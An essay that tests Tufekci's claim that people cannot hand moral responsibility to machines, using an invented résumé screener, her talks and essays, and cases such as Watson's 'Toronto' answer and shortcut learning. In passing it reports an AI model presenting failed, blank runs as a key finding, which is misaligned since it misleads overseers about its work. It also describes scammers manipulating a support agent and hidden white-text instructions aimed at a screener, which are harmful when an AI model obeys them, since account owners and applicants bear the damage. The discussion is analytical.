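# Can machine-learning systems be held to human moral standards when their errors do not resemble human errors?

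## How a learned system reaches a decision, and what a moral standard asks of it

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Employers, lenders, universities and courts use such systems to make or prepare decisions about people. When a person makes a decision of that kind, others ask whether it was fair and expect the person to be able to defend it. Whether these moral standards also suit learned systems is disputed, partly because the systems sometimes make non-human errors, which a competent person doing the same task would almost never make. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci discussed such errors in a 2016 talk, *Machine intelligence makes human morals more important*, and concluded that people cannot hand their moral responsibilities to machines. One of her examples was hiring.

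### An invented hiring screener

Suppose a parcel carrier gets far more applications for its customer-service centre than its recruiters can read, so it buys a screening system from a software firm. The firm that builds the system is the developer, and the carrier, which uses it on other people, is the deployer. One applicant, Leila, worked in a call centre for six years, then spent fourteen months away from paid work looking after her father.

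Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that a case like this involves two programs. The trainer uses records of past cases to produce the screener, which takes an applicant's details and returns a prediction. People make their choices at the trainer, where they decide which past workers to include in the records, what information to collect about each, and which outcome the screener should predict.

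That outcome, the target, is the hardest of these choices. The carrier wants good workers, but its records don't directly measure how good a worker is. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, if a police force's developer makes arrests the target, the screener will favour applicants likely to make arrests over those who would get on well with the neighbourhood. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) lists other possible targets, including scores from past screeners, scores from hiring managers, and measured performance on the job. Human scores are often the easiest to get, but they reflect the scorers' prejudices. The carrier's developer chooses "still employed after twelve months" because the carrier has that information for all 3,000 people it has hired and turnover costs it money.

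This is a defensible choice, but it already shapes who will get a job. If the carrier's shift patterns have driven out parents of small children, the records will show parents leaving early, and the screener will predict that they leave early. It cannot predict what would happen if the carrier changed the shifts. The records also cover only people the carrier hired, so nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem. Because of it, *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) trained its own résumé screener only on applicants the firm had interviewed, since it could not observe the potential of the others. Some vendors instead train on all applicants, which amounts to assuming that those who got no interview were poor candidates.

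Building a screener from an employer's own records was already common by 2019. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) reviewed the websites of 18 vendors of hiring assessments and found that eight offered assessments built on the client's own data.

### From the records to a score

Training searches for the combination of features that best reproduces the known outcomes of past workers, and the developer mostly leaves this search to the algorithm. Handedness gets no weight if left-handed employees stayed as long as right-handed ones, while gaps in employment count against an applicant if past workers with gaps tended to leave. The developer then tests the result on past workers whose records were not used in training.

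A feature given weight in this way is a proxy, meaning that it stands in for the target, which nobody can observe in advance. Some proxies are sensible, but others work for reasons that have nothing to do with the applicant. Suppose the carrier once hired mainly through an agency that was paid only if a recruit stayed a year. The agency chose people carefully and pasted every résumé into its own template, which wrote dates in figures. In the carrier's records, workers whose résumés have dates in figures are therefore more likely to have stayed, and the trainer gives that format weight. The test on unseen workers does not expose the mistake, because those workers came through the same agency and the template predicts well for them too.

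The simplest kind of screener, a logistic regression, adds up the weights to get a sum z and converts it into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose every applicant starts from 0.6. Leila gains 0.3 for her experience, loses 0.7 for the gap, and loses 0.5 because she wrote her dates in words. Her sum is −0.3, which gives a probability of 0.43. The carrier has set the cutoff at 0.50, so she gets a rejection letter and no recruiter opens her application.

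If the screener is well calibrated, a score of 0.43 means that about 43 in every 100 past workers with that score stayed the year. The score describes a group, so a carrier that rejects everyone at 0.43 should expect to reject many people who would have stayed. One such rejection therefore doesn't prove that anything has malfunctioned. Leila's case is different, because she would have scored 0.55 and gone through if her dates had been written in figures. The carrier is unlikely ever to notice this, as it has no record of how the people it rejected would have done.

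A proxy may also stand in for something the developer deliberately left out. Women more often care for relatives, so a penalty for gaps in employment affects them more often, even when the data has no column for sex. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) works through an employer whose model includes the applicant's undergraduate major, a feature closely tied to sex. The model recommends 60 men and 40 women with that feature and 50 of each without it. The projected profit per hire is $200,000 either way, so in this example the feature changed whom the model recommended without increasing the employer's projected profit. Barocas and Selbst (2014) had described the general pattern in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, where they explain that a regularity that looks like a useful discovery may reflect past exclusion.

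### Why nobody can read off the reasons

With only four weights to read, somebody at the carrier would have spotted the dates. Working screeners may have thousands of features, and the effect of one often depends on the values of many others. The agency's template would then be spread over spacing, punctuation and the order of headings, each with a small influence, rather than appearing as a single item. Tufekci made the same point about a more serious case, a screener that weeds out people likely to become depressed although it has no variable labelled depression. A system is opaque when neither its makers nor its users can tell from inspecting it why it produced a particular output.

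Kleinberg and colleagues accept that one cannot tell what an algorithm will do by reading its code, and they call this a mathematical impossibility. That is true of programs in general. With a hiring screener, anyone can compute the score, but the steps of the computation are not ones a person would recognise as considerations. Kleinberg and colleagues deny that this opacity is the main danger. The target, the data and the training procedure determine the screener, and an investigator with access can run the same case again with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a human recruiter. They therefore consider the screener more transparent than the recruiter, who may not know why he preferred one candidate and may invent a reason afterwards.

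This reply is strong when the worry is already known, such as a gap between men and women. An investigator who suspects the date format can confirm it in a minute, but people are unlikely to suspect it. The rerun also shows only that the dates made the difference, not why. And Leila lacks the access that the argument assumes. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves say that the benefits depend on rules that require firms to keep their data and models and open them to examination.

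### Language models and agents

Employers also screen résumés with language models. A language model is a learned system trained to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing, then trained further to give answers that people find useful. The carrier would write an instruction in ordinary words instead of assembling a table and choosing a target. What counted as a good applicant would depend partly on the wording of that instruction and partly on the model's training. The model usually produces text by sampling at random from possible continuations, weighted by their probability, so two runs on the same résumé can differ. An agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, where each step depends on the result of the last. It might look Leila up, write to her and cancel her interview, so its mistakes can include actions as well as scores.

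Such a model can respond to features that no one at the carrier has considered. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés written by people, had several language models produce their own versions, and then had the same models judge both. Most of the models preferred their own versions, even when content quality was held constant. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, an applicant who had used the same model as the employer was 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than an equally qualified one who had written unaided. Simple countermeasures, such as an instruction to ignore where a résumé came from, cut the preference by 17 to 63%. The models were of the GPT-4o generation, and the size of the effect may well differ in current ones.

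Biases also shift from one model to the next. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports an audit that used pairs of matched résumés to test fourteen models released over three years. The direction of racial bias reversed between generations. A carrier that upgrades its model could therefore change which applicants lose out, even if it keeps the same instruction.

### What a moral standard does

A standard of conduct is a rule or ideal by which people judge whether an action is acceptable, whoever or whatever performed it. For example, most recruiters would accept that they should not reject an applicant for something irrelevant to the job. A recruiter can use this standard to guide his decision, and his manager can use it afterward to judge that decision. If the recruiter broke it knowingly or carelessly, the standard also supports blame, which is a judgment that he is at fault, along with the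 resentment or censure that accompanies it.

We hardly distinguish these uses when we talk about a human recruiter, but we have to for the screener. No step in the screener's arithmetic amounts to consulting a rule, so the guidance has to reach the people who choose its target, features and cutoff. Judgment and blame raise separate questions, as do the carrier's and developer's duties to Leila.

In one sense, people can measure the screener's conduct by human standards. It rejected Leila because of how she wrote her dates, and rejecting someone on irrelevant grounds is wrong whether a person or a program does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) reports that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called this sort of assessment dispraise. He compared it to grading apples, because it ranks a thing without implying that the thing is responsible for its quality. American employment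 law has a standard that works this way. Under the "4/5 rule" that Raghavan and colleagues describe, an employer may be in legal trouble if one group's selection rate is below four fifths of the highest group's. If 50 of every 100 men pass and 35 of every 100 women do, the ratio is 0.7, whether a person or a program did the selecting. Other standards depend on motive. A recruiter who rejects Leila out of contempt for carers does something worse than one who misreads her dates, though she receives the same letter. The screener has no contempt, so that part of the human standard doesn't apply to it.

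The screener is to blame for the rejection in the causal sense, as a hurricane is to blame for a ruined harbour. Moral blame requires an agent with certain capacities. The Encyclopedia's list of these is contested at the edges, but it includes reflection, deliberation and self-determination, and whoever lacks them is exempt. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) openly assumes, without arguing for it, that AI systems are exempt because they lack freedom and consciousness. Even if he is right, the screener's exemption does not extend to the developer, who may have been negligent by failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken.

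*What do the developer and the deployer owe Leila?* "Responsible" can refer both to what a person must do and to what others may hold against them afterwards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these prospective and retrospective responsibility. The carrier had duties before Leila applied, such as checking what its screener scores highly, and it has others now that she has been turned down.

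One moral standard is answerability, the duty to explain and justify a decision to those it affects. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, takes being answerable to mean being open in principle to a demand for justification; whether criticism follows depends on whether the conduct broke a moral norm. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), goes further. He considers a lorry driver who runs over a child without being negligent. Kiener argues that the parents have a right to an answer because the driver caused a harm he had a duty to guard against, even if the answer is only that he did his best and failed. Many philosophers reject this. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the accident does not reflect the driver's. Kiener concedes that his argument is not conclusive, but offers it as the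 best account of what such a driver still owes.

Liability is a separate matter. In civil law it is the duty to pay for or repair a harm, and it may exist without fault. A carrier could compensate Leila in full without explaining anything, or give her a full explanation and owe her no money. Under Kiener's account, a deployer that took every precaution must still answer, but escapes blame by showing what it did. Under strict liability, the precautions make no difference. Duff (2024) explains in *The Reciprocity of Criminal Responsibility* that the criminal courts link liability to answering, since the defendant must answer the charge and becomes liable to punishment if he has no answer that clears him. Duff adds that being answerable always means being answerable to somebody, who must have the authority to ask.

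Leila is surely entitled to ask the carrier for reasons. Coeckelbergh bases the case for explainable systems on people in her position, who may demand reasons for what others do to them with AI. The carrier can defend its choice of target by citing the cost of turnover, and it can at least argue about the gap in her employment. It can offer a cause where the dates are concerned, if anyone finds one, but a cause is not a justification. If Coeckelbergh is right, Leila may also ask why the carrier gave the decision to a system it could not explain.

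## Tufekci's argument that machine intelligence makes human values matter more

Tufekci would take Leila's side. In her 2016 talk, a transcript of which is on the subtitling site Amara, she argues that a company stays responsible for a decision after it has passed the decision to a machine. She moves from anecdote to anecdote and never lists her premises, but the argument comes to something like this:

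1. People now ask computers questions that have no agreed right answer, such as whom a company should hire or which news a person should see.
2. For such questions there are no benchmarks of the kind engineers have for bridges and aircraft.
3. Learned systems are opaque, so where there is no agreed answer nobody can tell their errors from their successes.
4. These systems pick up human biases from their data, while the people using them believe they are doing neutral calculation.
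5. They also make non-human errors, which people do not expect and have not prepared for.
6. Therefore people cannot outsource their responsibilities to machines.

### Questions without an agreed answer

The contrast with engineering is partly right. Anyone can see whether a bridge has fallen down, whereas two sensible managers may disagree about which applicant was best even after watching all of them work. But Tufekci's list of questions without a right answer includes which convict is more likely to reoffend, and that can be checked after a year or two. ProPublica's journalists did this when they compared the predictions of COMPAS, a commercial risk score, with what defendants went on to do. People disagree about what a judge should do with such a prediction, for instance how many harmless people a court may lock up to stop one dangerous one.

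The parcel carrier's screener also involves both a question of fact and a question of value. Whether Leila would have stayed twelve months is a matter of fact, though nobody will ever learn the answer. The carrier settled the question of value, whether it should choose workers by how long they stay, when its developer picked the target. Bridges raise questions of value too, such as whose houses to knock down for the approach road, but nobody expects to answer them with load calculations.

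So Tufekci is right about the choice of a target and much less so about the predictions that follow from it. This also means that opacity doesn't hide all of a system's mistakes. A company sees how the people it hires turn out, so it can count the system's mistakes about them without understanding how the system works. It cannot count the mistakes about people it turned away, and it cannot tell from the count whether the system chose anyone on grounds the company would be willing to defend.

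### Rejecting people for a future illness

Tufekci's main example is a hiring system that might reject people on grounds of this sort. A friend of hers had built a system to predict depression from social-media data months before any symptoms, hoping it would help people get early treatment. At a conference for human-resources managers, Tufekci asked a manager from a very large company what would happen if her hiring system was rejecting people with a high risk of future depression without her knowledge. It might also be rejecting women likely to become pregnant in the next year or two, or choosing aggressive people because the workplace rewarded aggression. The numbers of men and women hired could still look balanced, and no variable in the system would be labelled "higher risk of depression". The manager said she didn't want to hear another word about it and walked away.

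Tufekci's example is hypothetical. For a screener to do this, its data would have to contain signs of future depression, and the company's records would have to show that workers who became depressed performed worse or left sooner. Her friend's result supports only the first condition, and only for a screener that uses social media, which offers more evidence than a résumé.

But if it did happen, the screener would be making no error by the measure its developer chose, because the people it rejected really were more likely to do badly. It would even outdo a human recruiter, who cannot detect a depression that hasn't begun. It would still be wrong, because healthy people would be turned down for jobs over an illness they might never have, and the company would not know it was doing this to them. This is a strong case, and it does not involve non-human errors.

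Tufekci goes too far, though, when she says that a company in this position wouldn't know where to begin to look, because she has just described a tool it could use. With applicants' consent, the company could run her friend's predictor on a sample of them and see whether the hiring system's scores fell as the predicted risk rose. The check would need sensitive data and would find only a problem that somebody had already thought of, which was also the trouble with Leila's date format, but it would have found this one. The manager's ignorance was therefore partly her own choice. This makes the example better support for Tufekci's conclusion than a fault nobody could have discovered, because it is hard to hold people responsible for something they couldn't have found out.

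### Ferguson and the Ice Bucket Challenge

In August 2014, protests broke out in Ferguson, Missouri, after a white police officer killed an African-American teenager. Tufekci saw the news all over her Twitter feed, which no algorithm filtered, but nowhere on Facebook. When she switched off Facebook's ranking algorithm, she found that her friends had been talking about the protests. The algorithm favored posts that drew likes, shares and comments, and people don't readily click "like" on a story of that kind. With few likes, the story probably reached fewer people and so got even fewer likes. That week Facebook instead showed her the Ice Bucket Challenge, in which people poured iced water over themselves for charity.

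What she saw after switching the algorithm off is decent evidence that the ranking had hidden the posts from her. Her explanation of why it hid them is an inference, and she presents it as one. She also says she looked into it and found that the problem was widespread, but she gives no figures in the talk.

Tufekci uses the case to show that audits, which she favours, are not enough. An auditor would have found the news feed working as Facebook had built it to, because the fault was in the goal Facebook chose, engagement. A newspaper editor who cared only about sales might have made the same choice, so here too the failure is a familiar human one, though on a platform that reaches far more people than a newspaper. Tufekci's statement that the machine made this decision for us is a little off, because it conflicts with her own conclusion. People at Facebook decided that engagement should determine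 what users see, and that decision led to what happened to the Ferguson story, even if none of them foresaw it.

A company in Facebook's position can always say that a neutral formula produced the result. Tufekci calls this "math-washing", the data scientist Fred Benenson's term for using mathematics to make a choice look objective. The managers at her conference were doing it in good faith, believing their systems would make hiring more objective. She counters with research that found Google showed women fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs than it showed men, and that searches for African-American names were more likely to bring up advertisements hinting at a criminal record.

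Tufekci's explanation, that the systems learn our biases and show them back to us, sometimes amplified, now looks too simple. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, the audit of fourteen language models, the direction of racial bias reversed between model generations. Past hiring records can't have reversed in the same three years, so the change is probably due partly to how developers train the models. Her point about false neutrality still holds, because an employer who believes its screener is neutral has no reason to test which groups it currently favors.

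### What "cannot outsource" means

Tufekci seems to mean both that it is impossible to outsource a responsibility to a machine and that it is possible but wrong. She says that AI gives nobody a "Get out of ethics free" card, which suggests that a company remains responsible even if it tries to pass its responsibility on. But she ends by urging people not to use algorithms to abdicate their responsibilities, which implies that they could.

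The two meanings fit together if we separate the work from the duty. The carrier can hand over the work of reading résumés, but it keeps its duty to treat applicants fairly. It can still behave as though it had handed over the duty too, by checking nothing and refusing to discuss it, like the manager at the conference. That is wrong because the carrier still has the duty.

People often pass responsibilities to other people. A surgeon, for example, leaves the anaesthetic to an anaesthetist, who then answers for it. If the carrier may pass the choice of staff, and some of the responsibility for it, to a recruitment agency, the argument needs a reason why it may not do the same with a screener. None of the five premises provides one, since an agency can also be opaque, biased and prone to baffling mistakes. The missing premise seems to be that a responsibility can pass only to someone who is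 able to take it on and answer for it, and that machines are not able to. Tufekci comes closest to saying this when she speaks of our responsibilities "to one another as human to human". Coeckelbergh explicitly assumes it.

Once the missing step is added, the impossibility follows without the five premises. An accountant, for example, is responsible for her accounts even though her calculator is unbiased and almost never wrong. The premises do support the more practical claim that a company handing over decisions of this kind must keep monitoring them. Opacity and questions of value are enough to support that claim on their own, as the depression and Facebook examples show.

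Non-human errors add something to the practical claim, but Tufekci's examples of them are poorly chosen. Near the end of the talk, she cites the Wall Street flash crash of 2010 and Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, which answered "Toronto" to a question about a US city. A quiz question has one right answer and a crash is obvious to everyone, so neither example has much to do with questions that have no agreed answer. She also jokes about missing out on a job because of a "stack overflow", but that is an ordinary programming fault, in which a program runs out of a reserved part of its memory, rather than something a system has learned.

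The premise fits hiring better if we count the use of an irrelevant reason as an error. People who disagree about whether Leila was the best applicant can still agree that the format of her dates should not have counted. But nobody is looking out for errors like this one. An employer knows roughly how recruiters go wrong. They favour people like themselves, for instance, so the employer can add a second interviewer. It has no such precaution against errors over date formats. If screeners made only human errors, the employer would still have to check them, but would have a much better idea of what to check for.

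Tufekci admits that a hiring system may be less biased than human managers in some ways. She encountered such bias as a teenage programmer, when her immediate managers hid from their own superiors that they had given a serious job to a girl in jeans and sneakers. Her conclusion about responsibility still holds, because an employer with a fairer hiring system is still responsible for what the system does. Her depression example also holds, since a system could treat men and women alike and reject both for the same predicted illness.

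The case for keeping the decision with people is weaker if the screener is fairer than the recruiters, because the carrier's reluctance to use it then harms applicants. Tufekci answers that people have always made mistakes, and that this is exactly her point, because we cannot escape the difficult questions. That is true, but it doesn't help someone choosing between a biased manager and a less biased machine. She may not have wanted to defend the manager, since she says we should use computation to make better decisions.

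### From the talk to "plausibility engines"

In December 2025, Tufekci gave a lecture at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS titled *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?* She started from the difference between machines and people, which she had left until the end of her earlier talk. She argued that generative AI, which produces text and images, does not work the way human intelligence does, and that people who picture it as a dim human slowly getting brighter will worry about the wrong things. She compared them to people who thought of the first cars as carriages without horses.

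The danger she described in that lecture exists even when the systems work. Societies use difficulty as a form of proof. A careful letter of application, for example, used to show that the applicant had made some effort, but it shows much less once a machine can write one in seconds. Tufekci calls a system capable of this "Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence", and she thinks it can do great damage whether or not anyone ever builds a machine that matches people's general intelligence.

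Tufekci gave a lecture with the same title in Britain in June 2026. According to Fulbright UK's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares about AI?* (2026), she called AI "a useful toaster", good at frequent and predictable tasks but likely to struggle with others, such as complex customer service. In law, she thought it well suited to wills and insurance, where a professional can check the result. She also pointed to the invented cases that lawyers had been citing in court filings.

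Tufekci's New York Times essay of 30 June 2026, *The Unstoppable Force of A.I. Hype Is Meeting One Immovable Fact*, opens with customer service going badly wrong. Most of the essay also appeared in the Oman Observer as *Don't get misled about AI, stop freaking out* (2026). In March, Meta had announced that an AI agent would replace human support for Facebook and Instagram users locked out of their accounts. Scammers persuaded the agent to give them more than 20,000 Instagram accounts, including the Obama White House's. Simanaitis (2026), in *Dr. Zeynep Tufekci Clarifies A.I*, quotes two more of her cases, Air Canada's chatbot and a McDonald's drive-through bot that added hundreds of dollars' worth of chicken nuggets to an order.

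Tufekci denies that these were coding errors. Language models, she writes, are "plausibility engines", a phrase she had used in a column the previous summer (Tufekci, 2025). They produce answers that are probable given their training data, but they cannot test whether those answers are correct. On this account, the support agent was working as designed, and the scammers had found wording that made handing over an account a probable response. She adds that developers can only nudge a model. Human raters reward the answers they like, which gradually makes the model too agreeable, and written instructions have less effect as a conversation gets longer.

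Tufekci makes an exception for work that can be checked automatically. Her main example is coding, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. In most other jobs, she predicts that language models will go on "skidding into disaster here and there" and that no upgrade will change this. Occasional disasters are a strange standard for judging machines, since swindlers also talk human support staff into handing over accounts. To show that the machine is worse, she would need to compare how often each is fooled, which the essay does not do.

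The essay also argues for keeping people involved because of their competence, whereas the talk's reason was responsibility. It says the remaining work needs someone with "at least a bit of common sense", as Simanaitis quotes Tufekci. This reason holds only while machines remain incompetent, so new evidence about their abilities could weaken the essay's argument but not the talk's.

### The essay against the record of late 2026

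The claim that language models do not reason has held up worst. In November 2026 AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, open since 1859. The proof, which Zvi Mowshowitz mentions in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, came through Anthropic's model Claude and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By then a rival model had scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and had helped solve long-open problems.

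Tufekci could reply that mathematics is verifiable work, which she exempted. That defends her prediction about jobs but not her account of the models. A proof checker can only test the proofs it is given. There are far too many plausible-looking arguments for a model to find a proof of a hard theorem by generating them blindly and discarding the failures, so a model that finds one must be picking out promising steps. One can still refuse to call that reasoning, but the refusal no longer helps predict what a model will be unable to do.

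Her claim that models cannot test their own output is also out of date, though less so. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a study of 936 AI agents that each produced a piece of research during a twelve-week experiment. The agents routinely corrected their own preliminary claims in public, but they often overlooked errors in the experimental code when the evaluation relied only on a paper's text. Running the code caught flaws that reading had missed. Tufekci's doubts therefore still have some force when models cannot check their output by running code.

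The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff regularly do, including graphic design and planning research projects. Graders held the results to the requirements they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models averaged 65% in October. They warn that this does not mean the models are two-thirds of the way to safely automating the tasks, because the models may have met the easier requirements first, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back work of this standard from a person.

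One of the failures would fit in Tufekci's essay. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. The claim was plausible but unfounded, although a hurried research assistant might have made it too.

Epoch published another round in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the top two on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard for an employee. But Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because the previous version of Fable usually got it right on the first attempt.

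Paid freelance work shows progress more clearly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share of projects the best agent completed at least as well as a paid professional rose from 2.5% to 15.8%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the time this took at about eight months. The 240 projects include architecture, animation and graphic design, and human evaluators have to judge the results, so upgrades do help with work that no program can mark. The agent still fell short on more than four fifths of the projects, so Tufekci's prediction about most jobs has not failed yet, but she had no good grounds for saying that no upgrade would change matters.

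Tufekci's distinction between verifiable work and other work has held up better than her explanation of it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The study of 936 agents also supports the distinction. In a blind comparison, the agents' papers scored higher than human papers for rigour, but only 20% of them introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers.

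Kapoor and colleagues don't treat this as a permanent limit. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and think the pace of change will depend more on how slowly people and organisations adapt. Tufekci claims that AI is visibly affecting coding jobs because a machine can check code. But Willison (2026) summarises an essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor find no support in the data for mass unemployment caused by AI, even among software engineers. If they are right, the fact that work can be checked is not enough to let an employer do without the worker.

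The best models now seem to make fewer of the mistakes that, as Tufekci put it in 2016, even a second-grader wouldn't make. Ethan Mollick writes in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Fable 5.2's unevenness no longer consists of simple errors or hallucinations (made-up facts). Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. Few people combine those two traits, so the error pattern may still be unusual by human standards. But Mollick and Mowshowitz are heavy users describing their impressions, and neither measured the error pattern.

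This progress may make work easier to check, but it does not settle the questions the talk began from, which have no agreed answer. Everyone agrees that Meta's agent should not have given scammers the Obama White House's account. The difficulty was in telling a scammer from the owner, and better models or tighter controls may solve that problem. Tufekci describes companies building rule-based programs to confine a model and check its results, and she allows that in theory these could make most jobs more like coding. The carrier could similarly test every new screener on how well it predicts who will stay for twelve months. Later models would probably do better on the test, but the carrier would still have to decide whether it is fair to turn someone away because she might leave.

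## How learned systems come to make errors that people would not

The carrier could have caught the date-format error if somebody had thought to test for it. Researchers have traced some non-human errors to their causes, so deployers have some idea what to test for. Some of these errors also resemble human errors more closely than Tufekci suggests in her talk.

### Why Watson answered "Toronto"

In February 2011 IBM's question-answering system Watson, one of Tufekci's examples, played the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* against two former champions. The last clue of the first match, in the category "U.S. Cities", described a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. Both champions wrote Chicago, while Watson answered Toronto.

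IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion* explains that hundreds of algorithms analysed each clue, proposed answers and scored the evidence for them, and that Watson became more confident in an answer as more of them independently reached it. Training on past clues determined how much each kind of evidence counted, and there was no list of conditions that an answer had to meet. The category heading was just one kind of evidence, and it counted for little. In *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'* (Markoff, 2011), the project's leader, David Ferrucci, attributes this to the data, which contained many cases where the heading was US cities and the answer was a country, a European city or a mayor.

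The low weight on the category heading was therefore sensible on average. But a weight only raises or lowers a candidate's score, whereas a person who reads "U.S. Cities" rules out foreign cities before she starts thinking about airports. Because the heading counted for so little, Watson had to choose between Chicago and Toronto almost entirely from the clue. The clue's second half leaves out the word "airport", and Watson could apparently make little of it. *IBM's Watson Wins in 'Jeopardy,' Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography* (Rashid, 2011) reports that Ferrucci also blamed the several American towns called Toronto and the Canadian city's baseball team, which plays in the American League. He thought the words "U.S. city" would have carried more weight in the clue itself.

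Watson's confidence in Toronto was about 14%, with Chicago second at 11%. Rashid puts the Toronto figure at about 30%, perhaps confusing it with another clue in the match, on which Watson's confidence was 32%. Watson would not have buzzed in at either level during the ordinary rounds, but every contestant must answer in the final round. Its answer included five question marks to signal low confidence, and it had bet only $947 of its more than $36,000.

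The Conference Board's *Eight Years Later, What Did We Learn from Watson Winning Jeopardy?* calls Watson's answer a "howler", an error people can recognize even if they don't know the right answer. The paper's own retelling of the clue swaps the hero and the battle, which is a more human kind of mistake. It is fair to say that no human would have given Watson's answer, since a contestant with no idea would have guessed a large American city. But Watson bet very little, and a sensible contestant with a 14% chance of being right would have done the same.

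Another clue in the match called for a period of art, and Watson named an artist. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy*, the human players understood the question but named the wrong period. These errors would all be scored the same, but only Watson gave the wrong kind of answer.

### Shortcuts in the training data

Leila lost her interview over a date format because of shortcut learning, in which a system relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in its training data but has nothing to do with the task. In a well-known real case, published in 2018, John Zech and colleagues studied neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable weights, that learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The X-rays came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health in Maryland. About 34% of the New York images showed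 pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from Maryland.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its mistakes on the labelled images. Because pneumonia rates differed so much between hospitals, a network could avoid many mistakes by recognising which hospital an image came from, and this was easy to do. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right in more than 99.9% of cases, partly because it used the small metal tokens that technicians place beside a patient to mark left and right. The pneumonia detector gave only a probability, so no one could tell from its output whether it had relied on a shadow on the lung or on a token.

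Zech and colleagues measured how often a system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to one without. Random guessing would get 50%, and ranking the images by hospital alone got 86%. The network got 93% on new images from the same two hospitals, but only 81.5% on images from a third, in Indiana. Like the carrier's test on workers from the same agency, the test on the original hospitals could not reveal the problem.

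People take shortcuts too. A pupil may notice that the longest option in a multiple-choice chemistry test is usually correct, but she knows that this pattern isn't part of chemistry and will stop relying on it when the teacher changes the test. A doctor may reasonably suspect pneumonia more often in a hospital where it is common, and he would adjust after moving to another hospital. The pneumonia network had not learned to distinguish the disease from the circumstances in which the hospitals had recorded it.

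### Changes that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a system gets it wrong, unlike a shortcut, which arises by accident. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such examples for image networks in 2013. In the best-known one, from a 2014 paper by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy, a network first labelled a photograph as a panda with 58% confidence. After the researchers changed each pixel by an amount too small to see, the network labelled it as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

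Their method calculates whether raising or lowering each number in the image would increase the network's error, then changes each number slightly in that direction. The formula is x′ = x + ε·sign(∇J), where x is the original image, x′ the altered image, ε the size of the change, J the error, and ∇J the list of rates at which the error changes with each number in the image.

Goodfellow and his colleagues explained the effect with a simple system that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n numbers and the weights have an average size of m, shifting every number by ε in whichever direction raises the total will raise it by ε·m·n. With 150,000 numbers, an average weight of 0.01 and a shift of 0.007, the total rises by 10.5, which is enough to change a label. Random noise of the same size would typically move the total by only about 0.03, because the changes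 mostly cancel out. This is why a system can do well on thousands of ordinary photographs, including blurred ones, and still be easy to fool on purpose.

In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found that images altered to fool networks also misled people somewhat more often when shown for less than a tenth of a second. People who have time to look at an altered picture of a panda still see a panda.

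Those networks are obsolete, but newer models have the same weakness. In 2025 Meghana Rajeev and colleagues tested language models trained to reason step by step. When a maths problem included the irrelevant remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, the models were more than twice as likely to answer wrongly. An applicant could likewise write an instruction to the screener in white letters on a white page, which a recruiter would not see. Attacks in plain language, like the scammers' on Meta's support agent, cause errors more like human ones, since similar tricks work on people.

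### The same question, asked again

A learned system can also answer a question correctly and later answer it incorrectly, without anyone interfering. In a language model, random sampling is enough to cause this. Rewording the question changes the numbers the model computes from, which shifts the odds of a correct answer. A person who has understood a question mostly forgets its exact wording and answers based on its meaning.

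*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions that people find easy. One shows some mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Each question had to test a single ability, be easy to explain and need no expertise, and a wrong answer had to look absurd. At least one of five models available in the spring of 2026 also had to get it wrong in four attempts. The researchers then added three close variants of each question, which gave 136 families of four, or 544 questions, more than half of them with images.

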